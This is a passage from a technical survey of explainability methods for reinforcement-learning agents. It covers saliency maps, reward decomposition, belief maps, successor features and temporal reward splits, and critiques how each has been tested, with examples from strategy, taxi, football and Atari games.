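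Editing whole objects avoids some of the problems with blurring or masking patches, because the game could produce some of the edited states, such as one where a friendly fort has become an enemy fort. Other edits can create inputs that never occurred in training. The 2019 paper describes removing a tank by setting its pixels in the tank grid to zero, and in the journal version each edit changes the input only for the kind of information under test. The other grids would then still hold the tank's health and allegiance, leaving an object with no type. Similarly, a big fort changed to a small one could keep more health than the game allows a small fort to have.

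A bright patch can also be irrelevant to the agent's choice. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method called SARFA, which requires a feature's saliency to be both specific and relevant to the action being explained. A raw change in one component Q-value may not meet either requirement. If turning a city into a fort changed the city-damage bar by 30 points for all four attacks, the city would be bright on all four maps but would not affect which attack the agent prefers.

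### Whether brightness means the same for every bar

The raw changes are in points, like the bars. Before displaying them, the researchers found the largest change across 16,855 games for each combination of reward component and kind of edit. They divided every map by the relevant maximum, so all values lie between 0 and 1, and coloured the values from black through red, orange and yellow to white.

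Brightness therefore keeps its meaning within one component and one kind of edit. If one fort is twice as bright as another on the friend/enemy map for the same bar, editing it moves the bar twice as far. The same goes for two different game states, and for two possible attacks, since they share a maximum. Between components, the comparison breaks down, as two invented bars show:

| Component | Bar | Change after the edit | Largest change on record | Brightness as displayed | Brightness on one shared scale |
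|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly fort damaged | −60 | 100 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Town or city damaged | −9 | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

The patch for the small bar is brighter, even though the edit behind it changes the agent's total by 8 points and the edit behind the other patch changes it by 100. A viewer could easily conclude that the agent's decision depends mostly on the city. A shared scale puts the patches in the right order, but it makes the small bar's map almost black, so the map no longer shows which objects that bar depends on. Printing the maximum next to each separately scaled map would solve both problems, since multiplying the brightness by the maximum recovers the points.

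The same problem affects the five maps for a single bar. Anderson and colleagues scaled the maps to make the kinds of information comparable, and the scaling does show how close each change comes to its maximum. But a 30% change in health and a complete change of sides are edits of very different sizes, and each has its own maximum, so a white patch for health next to an orange one for allegiance doesn't mean that health matters more. The researchers nevertheless asked people who saw the maps which one was most important at each decision.

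A maximum over 16,855 games also depends on the most extreme case. If the largest change is 200 and nearly all the others stay below 40, most maps will never get brighter than 0.2. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that scaling by the maximum without cutting off outliers can make a map uninformative. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends using one scale for a whole set of heatmaps and basing it on the 99th percentile instead of the maximum. Anderson and colleagues had already used one scale per component for all game states, but they based it on the maximum.

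### What 124 people learned from the explanations

The participants were not computer science students and had never taken a course in AI. The researchers divided them into four groups of about 31. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. Before each of the agent's 14 decisions, participants predicted which object it would attack. They then saw its choice, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent worked. The researchers gave 25 marks for each of four points: that the agent behaves consistently, maximizes its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few marks for subtler observations and deducted some for errors.

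People who saw both explanations gave better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = .005). A difference this large would arise about once in 200 times if the explanations had no effect. The published variances imply a gap of about 23 marks. Comparing everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who did not gave p = .0123, while the same comparison for saliency maps gave p = .0858, which misses the usual threshold of .05. Saulières summarizes the study as showing that people understood the agent better when the explanation included reward decomposition.

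The marking probably favoured the bars. The tutorial introduced them as the AI's prediction of its future score, which nearly tells participants that the agent maximizes its score. Of the 46 participants who made that point, 36 had seen bars. Making it earned 25 marks, so this alone accounts for a difference of about 10 marks between the average scores of people with and without bars. The result for saliency maps has a different weakness, because the two groups with maps did not get the same ones. The group with both explanations could see four rows of maps, while the group with only saliency maps saw a single row for the chosen action.

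The predictions showed no overall benefit. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues reanalysed them in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), giving partial credit to people who picked an action the agent rated nearly as high as its own choice. The four groups still did not differ significantly, whether the credit depended on the predicted action's rank (p = .59) or its Q-value (p = .87). An earlier experiment, reported in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), found object saliency maps no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting a Pac-Man agent's behaviour.

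Prediction is an imperfect measure of understanding. Gyevnar and Towers say that predictions are easy to verify but that the right answer is sometimes easy to guess. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people without any explanation predicted correctly. The bars did seem to help at three decisions that involved enemy tanks. The agent ignored a tank unless it was the only enemy, and both groups with bars predicted this better than the groups without them. Some participants explained that destroying a fort brings more points than destroying a tank.

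At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to overload, and quote a participant who found it confusing to pick out the main factor from the maps and bars. The pattern is weak evidence, because if all four groups were equally good, it would still occur by chance at three or more of the 14 decisions about one time in ten.

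The time data are better evidence of overload. Participants with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At every decision, their extra time also exceeded the extra time for bars and the extra time for maps added together. But they had up to four times as many maps to read, so these results don't necessarily mean that combining the two kinds of explanation is hard in itself. Groups with bars also reported higher mental demand than the group with only saliency maps (p = .007).

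Participants who saw both bars and maps seem to have made little use of the maps. Some participants predicted the agent's next move by imagining what its next explanation would look like. In the group with both, 91% of these imagined explanations involved only the bars, and two people combined bars and maps. Nobody asked the participants to check the maps against the bars. A full check would have meant looking at 120 maps per decision, five for each of the 24 bars.

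### The exaggerated danger to allies

The most useful case for comparing the two explanations is the "paranoia" that the agent learned from its exploratory moves. The agent's bars for damage to friendly units were faithful, but they were too negative for the greedy policy.

Koujalgi and colleagues report that, at the first decision, the agent's total Q-values for the four attacks were 31, −28, −284 and −313. The attack it chose earned 121 points immediately, 21 for damaging the target and 100 for destroying it. If the networks predicted this reward correctly, the remainder of the Q-value is 31 − 121 = −90. Dividing by the discount factor of 0.9 gives −100, so the agent expected to lose 100 points from the next decision onwards. Some of this pessimism may be realistic, because the agent loses points when enemies damage it or its allies.

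Exploration could plausibly explain much of the rest. Two of the four objects at that decision were friendly. If the two lowest Q-values belong to them, attacking a friend is worth about 330 points less than the best choice. Near the end of training the agent picked a random target one time in ten, so on maps like this one it would hit a friend about once in 20 decisions, losing an average of 16 or 17 points per decision. With discounting, that adds up to about 45 points over three further decisions and 165 over an endless game. Nobody measured the error directly. Doing so would require letting the greedy agent play on from these states and recording the points for each component.

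Only eight participants identified the paranoia, and all eight had seen reward bars. Half of the 124 participants had seen them, so chance alone would produce this result only about once in 300 times. This is good evidence that the bars exposed the error, although most people who saw them still missed it. Saliency maps instead drew attention to how the agent's behavior changed when it was close to death. Of the 15 people who noticed this change, 10 had seen maps.

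The marking scheme defines the paranoia as the agent expecting penalties if it lives too long, because it might later meet a map with only allies on it, or one where an enemy tank kills something. This is broader than a fear of hitting the allies on the current map. The best-scoring participant even suggested that the agent attacked the largest and healthiest bases to take more damage and die sooner.

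If that reading is right, it is wrong to assume that the heatmap for "friendly fort damaged" should be bright over friendly forts. The forts on the current map are little help in predicting damage to forts on later maps. That depends on how long the agent will survive, and so on its own health and how hard its target can hit back. A correct heatmap could therefore be bright over the agent's own tank and the enemy fort and dark over every friend, and a viewer would probably take it for a mistake.

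### The experiment that is missing

The study did not test whether each map correctly identified the inputs behind its bar. Each map accurately records how far the bar moves after a particular edit to the pixels, but this may not reveal which inputs the network normally uses. The edit may have produced an impossible input, or the network may get the same information from another object. The participants' better descriptions don't show that the maps were correct, since people can learn a lot from the bars while ignoring the maps. The pairing is still in use. *TalkToAgent* offers both feature attributions and component Q-values for one agent, though its attributions explain the action's total value, not the separate bars.

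Researchers could have tested the saliency maps directly with the same game and agent. They would generate several hundred game maps, drawing the type, health and allegiance of each object independently so that no object provides information about another. For each bar, they would pick the object that the saliency maps mark as most important, measured in points, and one that the saliency maps leave dark. To keep all seven input grids consistent, they would replace each of the two objects in the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues did when they tested claims about Atari agents. The saliency maps would pass if replacing the bright object moved the bar much further than replacing the dark one.

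The heatmaps should also do better than the simple rule that the object under attack matters most for the bars of that attack. This rule will usually be right, so a map that shows nothing more adds nothing. Some trials should replace two dark objects at once, because the network may be able to make up for the loss of either one but not both.

Because each component has its own network, another test is to replace one network's weights with random numbers and recompute its maps, which should then change. Judging the result by eye would be a mistake, because these maps can be coloured only where there are objects, so the outlines will look much the same whatever the network has learned. *A Note about* (2018), a short paper on explaining image classifiers, attributes a similar illusion to the use of absolute values. It found that the sign of a pixel's attribution was highly sensitive to the network's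 weights, but maps of absolute values hardly changed as the weights became random.

The exaggerated danger to allies would need a separate test that varies only the agent's health. If the agent expects to damage allies more the longer it lives, more health should make the bars for friendly damage more negative, and the health maps for those bars should be bright over its own tank. One could then continue training with decomposed Q-learning, whose targets leave out the random moves. This should shrink the penalties for friendly damage, and if the maps were right about the source of the error, the raw saliency of the agent's health should also fall.

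## Blackjack, taxi and Atari: splitting a value by future state and by future time

The strategy-game agent's bars showed that it expected to lose points over its allies, but not on which map or how many decisions later, which is where the two readings of its "paranoia" differ. To settle such questions, researchers split a Q-value by the situations the agent expects to pass through, or by the time at which it expects each reward. The first kind of split is more common. Saulières counts 16 works that explain an action by expected future states and 10 that use expected rewards. Reward bars can also be checked against either split.

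### How an agent learns a belief map

Yau and colleagues have the agent fill in two tables as it learns. The first holds the usual Q-values. The second, $H$, holds a whole map for each state and action, with one entry for every state and action that might come later. Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ has brought the reward $R(s,a)$ and led to state $s'$, where the action with the highest Q-value is $a^*$. Both tables then move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target:

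$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,R(s,a) + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*)\,\bigr]$$

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,H(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,H(s',a^*)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The second rule is the same as the first, except that it counts visits instead of rewards. Each entry of a belief map is therefore a kind of component Q-value, for a made-up reward of 1 that the agent would get only at that entry's state and action. As in decomposed Q-learning, every entry uses the same next action, the one with the highest total Q-value, so they all describe the same future.

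Multiplying the visits by the rewards gives back the Q-value:

$$\sum_{x} H(s,a)[x]\;R(x) = Q(s,a)$$

where $x$ runs over all pairs of a state and an action. For going right in the corridor, that is 0.9 × (−2) for the hazard plus 0.81 × 10 for the gold, or 6.3.

The proof goes by induction on the number of updates. Before training, both tables contain only zeros, so both sides of the equation are 0. Now suppose that the equation holds for every state and action after some number of updates. The next update changes the two tables for only one pair $(s,a)$. Multiplying the new map by the rewards gives

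$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_x H_{\text{new}}(s,a)[x]\,R(x) &= (1-\alpha)\sum_x H(s,a)[x]\,R(x) + \alpha\Bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_x H(s',a^*)[x]\,R(x)\Bigr] \\
&= (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*)\bigr] = Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)
\end{aligned}$$

The single 1 in $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ picks out $R(s,a)$ in the first line. In the second line, the assumption lets us replace each remaining sum with a Q-value. So the equation still holds after the update, and therefore after every update.

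The proof uses the zero initial values only in its first step. Programmers sometimes start all Q-values high to make an agent try every action, and then the two sides of the equation initially differ. An update turns the difference $D(s,a)$ into $(1-\alpha)D(s,a) + \alpha\gamma D(s',a^*)$, so with a discount factor below 1 the difference shrinks toward zero if the agent keeps updating every entry. The proof also requires a reward that depends only on the state and action. If the same action in the same state sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes −1, each Q-value update uses the reward received, while $R$ can hold only the average, so the equation becomes approximate.

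The map can satisfy the equation and still be inaccurate. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the agent has stepped from the hazard to the gold only once. The Q-value of that step is now 5, and the map shows 0.5 visits. Both are half the correct values of 10 and 1, but the equation still holds because 0.5 × 10 = 5.

### How far the impossibility theorem reaches

Collecting the map during training is inconvenient, but Yau and colleagues justify it with an example of two paths that are each worth exactly 2. If one agent intends to take the first path and another intends to take the second, a method that uses only this value has to give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

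One counterexample rules out a method that always works, but it doesn't show that recovery usually fails, as a conference reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper pointed out. In the corridor, recovery is easy for anyone who has the whole Q-table, knows the rewards and knows that moves always go as intended. Going right has a value of 6.3 and brings no immediate reward, so the next cell must be worth 6.3 / 0.9 = 7, and only one cell has that value. The next step has a reward of −2, so the cell after that must be worth (7 + 2) / 0.9 = 10, and again only one cell matches.

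This trick fails in the two-path example because of a tie, but it also fails without a tie when an action's outcome is random. If an action can lead to any of three cells, its Q-value gives only the probability-weighted average of their values, and many different sets of probabilities give the same average.

Anyone who still has the game can also let the trained agent play on and record where it goes, and the same reviewer asked what belief maps add to that. *TalkToAgent* does roughly this, using a simulator to generate the most probable future after an action and then splitting the rewards along it by component and by time, without retraining. A belief map shows the future the agent has learned to expect, which can differ from what will happen when it plays on. Yau and colleagues answered the reviewers with a constructed case of such a mismatch. The meta-reviewer still called the mismatch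 a major assumption and asked for experiments showing that it arises in the real world.

The strategy-game agent gives a fairly good reason to take the mismatch seriously, because its "paranoia" came partly from random attacks on allies during training. A belief map trained in the same way would include those attacks, but a simulation of the greedy policy would omit nearly all of them and would not explain why the bars for friendly damage were so negative.

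### Blackjack, cart-pole and taxi

Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on three small games from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. In its version of blackjack, the state consists of the player's total, the dealer's one visible card and whether the player holds an ace that can count as 11. The belief map for drawing a card covers the totals the player might reach. If the player has 15 and no such ace, each total from 16 to 21 has a 1 in 13 chance, and the player has a 7 in 13 chance of going over 21 and losing.

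One reviewer wondered why the dealer's hand never changed on these maps. This is probably because the dealer draws only after the player has stopped, and the state doesn't include the cards drawn. Those cards decide who wins, so the reward for stopping at 18 can be 1, 0 or −1. Blackjack therefore doesn't meet the proof's condition on rewards, and the equation can be expected to hold only on average.

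In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The maps from a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that predicts Q-values, were fuzzier than those from a table. A reviewer asked whether the maps showed anything beyond the agent doing something reasonable. The objection is fair, since any agent that balances the pole will expect it to stay near upright. Checking the maps against the rewards doesn't help either, because cart-pole gives 1 point for every step. Multiplying a map by the rewards therefore adds up the visits, and a map with the right total passes the check even if it puts the visits in completely the wrong places.

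In the taxi game, a taxi drives around a small grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off. The belief map shows the taxi's expected route. Yau and colleagues also compared pairs of maps, and described a bias in the network-based agent that one reviewer could not see in the picture. The paper gives the discount factor as 1 but its supplement gives 0.9, which affects how to read the colours. With a factor of 1, every cell that the taxi is certain to cross once has the same colour. With 0.9, a certain visit ten steps away counts as only 0.35 of a visit, so a faint cell may be either distant or unlikely to be visited.

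The guarantee does not hold for neural networks. The proof assumes that the tables start at zero and that each update changes one entry of each table by exactly the fraction $\alpha$. A network starts with random weights, and adjusting it for one state changes its output for others. If separate networks predict $Q$ and $H$, they can also make different errors. Yau and colleagues recovered Q-tables by multiplying belief maps by rewards. For an agent with ordinary tables and fixed rewards, comparing this product with the learned Q-values only checks the program for bugs. For a network, the comparison tests the map itself, because the gap measures how far the map has drifted from the Q-values the agent uses to choose its actions.

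The other obstacle, as a reviewer noted, is the size of the maps. Even the standard taxi game, which is played on a 5 × 5 grid, has 500 states and 6 actions, which gives 3,000 Q-values. Each Q-value needs a map with 3,000 entries, for a total of 9 million numbers.

Another reviewer liked the maps but did not see how anyone could confirm or refute people's interpretations of them, and suggested building an agent whose intentions are known beforehand. Reward decomposition takes less work but is only a partial check.

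### Checking a belief map against the reward bars

The total Q-value is a weak test of a belief map, because errors can cancel. In the corridor, a false map with no visits to the hazard and 0.63 to the gold gives the same total as the true one:

| Map for going right | Visits to hazard | Visits to gold | Hazard part | Gold part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | 0.81 | −1.8 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
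| False | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

If the agent has also learned component Q-values, one can compare the map with each bar separately:

$$\sum_{x} H(s,a)[x]\;R_c(x) = Q_c(s,a) \qquad \text{for every component } c$$

The bars are 8.1 for gold and −1.8 for the hazard. The false map gives 6.3 and 0, so it fails twice.

The same induction also proves this equation for an agent that learns its component values in tables by decomposed Q-learning, because each component has the same update rule and the same next action $a^*$, with $R_c$ in place of $R$. A match is therefore automatic for such an agent, but not for one that uses neural networks, where the comparison can reveal real errors.

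Comparing the belief map with the bars can also reveal errors in the bars. For example, the agent trained with HRA in the unlocked corridor paces between two cells forever. A belief map that follows the agent's own choices has 5.3 discounted visits to the step right, 4.7 to the step back and none to anything with a reward. Every component should therefore be 0, but the HRA bars are 8.1 for gold and 3.6 for the exit. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the map or the bars are wrong. To find out, one would let the agent keep playing and count what it collects.

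How much we can infer about the map from the bars depends on how the rewards are spread out. With locked doors, the corridor has five possible moves. Gold, hazard and exit each belong to a different move, so each bar determines the visit count for one move. The other two are the opening moves, left and right, and we are given which one the agent makes, so the three bars determine the entire map.

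That no longer holds when two places give the same reward. Suppose the corridor forks after the hazard, with a gold bar worth 10 in each branch, and the agent intends to take the upper one. The true map has 0.81 visits to the upper gold and none to the lower. A map with the two swapped, or with 0.405 visits to each, also gives 8.1 for gold and −1.8 for the hazard. The bars are the same for all these futures unless the designer makes "upper gold" and "lower gold" separate components, as van Seijen and colleagues did with their fruits. No bar depends on visits to places without a reward, so if an agent planned a long detour through empty cells on its way to a reward, the bars would determine only how late the reward arrives.

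A further check uses the rules of the environment. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that discounted visits must satisfy a flow equation. Roughly, the visits to a place must come from the places that lead to it, reduced by one step of discounting. In the original corridor, the agent can reach the gold only from the hazard, so visits to the gold must be 0.9 times visits to the hazard. The false map fails because it gives 0.63 for the gold and 0 for the hazard. The flow check also covers cells without rewards, which the bars can't do. It requires knowing how the environment moves from one state to the next and, at the fork, the agent's policy too, since the agent could take either branch.

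### Successor features and a football model

Belief maps belong to an older family of methods. In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation, which describes a state by the discounted number of future visits to every other state. A belief map is essentially this for states and actions together, under the greedy policy. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the visits with totals of any chosen features $\phi$ of a move:

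$$r = \phi^{\top} w \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w, \qquad \psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\phi_0 + \gamma\phi_1 + \gamma^2\phi_2 + \dots\bigr]$$

The weights $w$ are the reward per unit of each feature, and the successor features $\psi$ are the discounted feature totals that the agent expects. With one feature for every possible move, $\psi$ is a table of visits. With features that count gold bars, steps onto hazards and exits, going right in the corridor gives $\psi$ = (0.81, 0.9, 0) and $w$ = (10, −2, 5), and each product of matching entries is one of the reward bars. The same formula covers belief maps and reward decomposition, which differ only in how finely they divide the future.

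Barreto and colleagues observe that, if only a few moves bring any reward, having more features than rewarded moves is pointless. This is right for computing a Q-value, but the extra entries matter for explaining one, because they are the information a belief map adds to the bars. These entries can't be checked by comparing them with rewards.

Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that learning the successor features $\psi$ is equivalent to learning the value of a single policy. Changing the weights $w$ while keeping $\psi$ fixed therefore gives the value of the old behaviour under the new rewards. It does not show what the agent would do if it were trained on those rewards.

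Suppose the corridor's doors are unlocked and someone raises the hazard's penalty from 2 to 10. With the old visits, going right is now worth 8.1 − 9 = −0.9. A retrained agent would turn back after going right and leave by the exit, which is worth 3.6. Left is still better at 4.5, so the ranking doesn't change in this case, but the new bars for going right describe a path over the hazard that a retrained agent wouldn't take. Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies and using, for each action, the policy that gives the highest value.

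*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, October 2026) uses this kind of split on real matches. It values the actions of all 22 players with tracking data from 95 matches in Japan's J1 League. For an attacker, the three features are the value of a shot (weight 1.0), an adjustment for losing the ball outside the attacking third of the pitch (−0.5), and whether the ball is in that third (0.2). The researchers set these weights by hand.

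In one scene, the best move for a player without the ball was backward and to the right. When Ide and colleagues raised the weight on the attacking third to 1.0, the best move became forward and to the right. They warn that this is a sensitivity analysis of fixed predictions and does not re-estimate the values under a new policy. The features also depend on how teams played in the 2023 season, because the model learned from the next action each player actually took and all of its training matches came from that season. A team that valued the attacking third five times as much would play differently, and the features would change.

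A feature with a weight of 0.2 also doesn't necessarily matter a fifth as much as one with a weight of 1.0, because the features are on different scales. By the published definitions, a shot counts only once, for at most 1, while the third feature adds 1, without discounting, for every tenth of a second that the ball stays in the attacking third. Five seconds there would add 50, or 10 after multiplying by the weight of 0.2, which is more than any shot. The separately scaled saliency maps had the same problem, and it would be better to show each feature multiplied by its weight.

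There is also little evidence yet that the model's bars are accurate. Ide and colleagues measured prediction error as a sum over the three features, so a reader can't tell which features the model predicts well. Across 20 teams, the average Q-value correlated at 0.29 with expected goals over the season. Ide and colleagues present this result as exploratory, and a correlation of that size would arise by chance about one time in five.

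*Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026), the newest work in this family, calculates $\psi$ for one fixed policy, such as moving at random, and lets the agent act greedily on the resulting values. This avoids relearning $\psi$ every time the agent's behaviour changes. In a small maze with two alternating goals, these agents kept a nearly maximal return after each change of goal, while a DQN lost most of its return. A visit map from such an agent would be faithful, since the agent computes its Q-values from it, but it would show where the fixed policy goes rather than the path the agent is about to take.

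### Splitting a value by time step

Belief maps become unmanageable in Atari games, where the number of possible screens is astronomical. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, drop the places and keep the times. Their network predicts the next $N$ rewards one by one, plus a last number for everything later:

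$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^i r_i\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i \ge N} \gamma^i r_i\Bigr]$$

They illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down is worth 3.52. Split by time, the values are 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for down. Both routes pay 4 points before discounting, and the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

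During training, the target for the first output is the reward just received. The target for each later output is the previous output's prediction for the next state, multiplied by the discount factor. For going right in the corridor, the targets for the second and third outputs are 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because the first and second outputs in the next cell are −2 and 9. Towers and colleagues first tried adding up the outputs and training only the sum, as in ordinary Q-learning. The outputs did not converge to the right rewards, which is unsurprising because infinitely many splits have the same sum.

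They trained new networks to imitate existing DQN agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, first on 1 million stored steps and then on 4 million steps of play. One run took only about 7 hours on a single Nvidia V100 graphics card and processed about 10% fewer steps per second than ordinary DQN training.

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
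| Space Invaders | 1324 | 1444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2433 | 2756 |

These scores come from one training run per game, with 25 separate rewards. They are no evidence that the method improves play, but it evidently doesn't ruin it. The new agent's Q-values were also close to the old agent's. But any explanation describes the new network, and whether it applies to the original agent depends on how similar the two are in the state being explained, which an average over many states doesn't show.

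Towers and colleagues used 40 separate rewards for the explanations. The agent's predictions put a reward every 8 or 9 steps in Space Invaders and every 15 in Breakout. Since training capped each reward at 1 point, they read an expected reward of 0.6 at a given step as a 60% chance of scoring at that step. In their Space Invaders example, the first two peaks are sharp, at 6 and 15 steps. The fourth is spread over steps 30 to 40, which shows uncertainty about when that reward will come rather than whether it will.

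Towers and colleagues argue for these plots by noting that they match what people know about the games, where a player can shoot aliens or break bricks only every so often. That makes the plots plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. Towers and colleagues did not count how often a reward arrived at the predicted step, though this would have been easy.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* tests its method on a taxi that burns fuel and gets stuck in traffic one move in ten. For each future step, the method predicts the probability of events such as a pickup or running out of fuel. With 10 units of fuel, it predicts a drop-off after 9 or 10 steps, but with 9 units it predicts that the taxi will refuel first. Multiplying each probability by the event's reward splits the Q-value by both time and kind of reward.

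The grid is small enough to calculate the exact probabilities. Typical errors were between 0.002 and 0.024, but the largest ranged from 0.12 to 0.78, depending on the event, and the worst was for an action the taxi would not have chosen. So the method is reliable on average, but an individual chart can be badly wrong, particularly one that explains why the agent rejected an action. Most of the errors were underestimates, which the paper attributes to starting all predictions at zero. The half-visit to the gold early in training has the same cause, which suggests that Yau and colleagues' belief maps will also show too few visits wherever the agent has had little practice.

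The two temporal methods test different things. The taxi's predictions come from separate models trained after the policy was complete, so comparing them with exact probabilities measures whether they are accurate about the world. The Atari agents choose actions by adding the 40 predictions and the remainder, so those numbers are faithful in the same narrow sense as reward bars, whether or not the predicted rewards arrive. The Atari method would suit the strategy-game agent better. Splitting that agent's bar for friendly damage by time would separate predicted damage to allies on the current map from predicted damage to allies it would meet later if it survived.

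### A saliency map for each step

Each predicted reward is an output of the network, so each can have its own saliency map. Towers and colleagues made these maps with Grad-CAM, which finds the regions that influence an output by using the slope of that output with respect to the features in one of the network's layers. For a scene in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the map for the reward one step ahead was bright over the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead was brighter over the bricks. This makes sense because the ball could be almost anywhere within 40 steps, but the remaining bricks still limit what it can hit.

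A split by time also makes the linking assumption easier to state. In Breakout, the ball, paddle and bricks all matter at some point, so it is hard to say where a heatmap for the total Q-value should be bright. A reward on the next step is possible only if the ball is about to touch a brick, so the output for the next step should depend on the ball's position and the bricks near it. If the heatmap for that output were bright over a distant corner of the wall, that would need explaining.

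The picture comparing the two steps is less trustworthy, because Towers and colleagues scaled each map separately before subtracting one from the other. Suppose the ball has an influence of 2 on both rewards, while the bricks have an influence of 1 on the near reward and 4 on the far one. Dividing each map by its maximum gives the ball a value of 1 in the near map and 0.5 in the far one. The difference map then shows the ball losing importance, although its influence hasn't changed. Subtracting the raw maps would avoid this. Ideally the discount would be removed first, since their factor of 0.99 shrinks the reward at step 40 to about two thirds of its size.

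It is also unclear what the far map explains. In the paper's formula, the 40 separate rewards run from the current step to step 39, and the last output collects everything from step 40 onwards. If the map labelled step 40 belongs to that last output, it covers the rest of the game, and the bricks would be bright for a much simpler reason.

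## Breakout and other Atari games: testing heatmaps by intervention

Towers and colleagues interpreted their Breakout heatmaps by eye, and most published interpretations of such heatmaps have no stronger evidence behind them. To test an interpretation, an experimenter changes something in the game, the image or the network, and checks whether the heatmap and the agent respond as the interpretation implies. Researchers developed these tests for agents without decomposed rewards, but the tests can also be used on a single component Q-value of a decomposed agent, where some of them give clearer results.

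### Claims that an experiment can refute

All 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues collected treat a bright region as something the agent focuses on, and 40 also explain the agent's behaviour. Three had further evidence, which came from how the agents played. In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers suspected that an agent had memorized its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it, and the agent passed the pellet by. In Space Invaders, an agent kept shooting from the left edge even after researchers turned the enemy formation upside down and the tactic stopped working. In Seaquest, a submarine game, researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to surface for air, and they watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

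Other claims cannot be checked. One paper reported that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would refute this. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims in a fixed form that names a salient concept, a learned representation and a resulting behaviour. Such claims can be checked, because if the concept changes in a way that the representation should cover, the heatmap and the behaviour should change with it.

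Atrey and colleagues made these changes to the game's state instead of its pixels. They used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can place every object and the program then draws the screen. The ideal change keeps the concept under test and alters everything else about it, such as its position. If the change also alters something else that matters, the experimenter can't tell which alteration had the effect.

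### The Breakout tunnel

In Breakout, a ball that gets through a tunnel in the wall can destroy the top bricks from behind. Trained agents dig these tunnels, which are often bright on their heatmaps. In the fixed form, the popular claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognize a partly finished tunnel, and this makes it aim the ball there.

Atrey and colleagues tested this on an agent trained with A2C, an actor-critic method. They shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel without changing its shape. The heatmap became dimmer at the tunnel when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left. Neither this nor mirroring the scene reproduced the original heatmap pattern. The brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so it is poor evidence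 that the agent recognizes tunnels in general.

This doesn't rule out a narrower skill, since an agent that always digs on the same side may have learned to use a tunnel only there. The experiment measured how the heatmap changed, not how often the agent still hit the ball into the relocated tunnel.

### The score and the enemies in Amidar

Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. On the heatmaps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways:

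- reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replace it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- hold it at one value for the whole game
- start it at 3,000 and count down

Atrey and colleagues averaged the first 1,000 steps of 50 games for each change to the score display. All four changes made the agent earn less, to different degrees, usually because it died earlier. The saliency of the score still varied over time much as it usually did. They conclude that the heatmap does not determine the behaviour. This is correct, but changing only the display made the agent play worse, so the agent did depend on those pixels, as the heatmap indicated. The heatmap did not show how the agent used them.

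For the object-masking maps, changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in saliency, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.27. The main text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, while the appendix gives p-values below .001 for three of the four. This discrepancy matters little because the p-values seem to treat 1,000 consecutive steps as independent, which they are not. The analysis also set saliency to zero and froze the reward once an agent died, which could create a correlation by itself.

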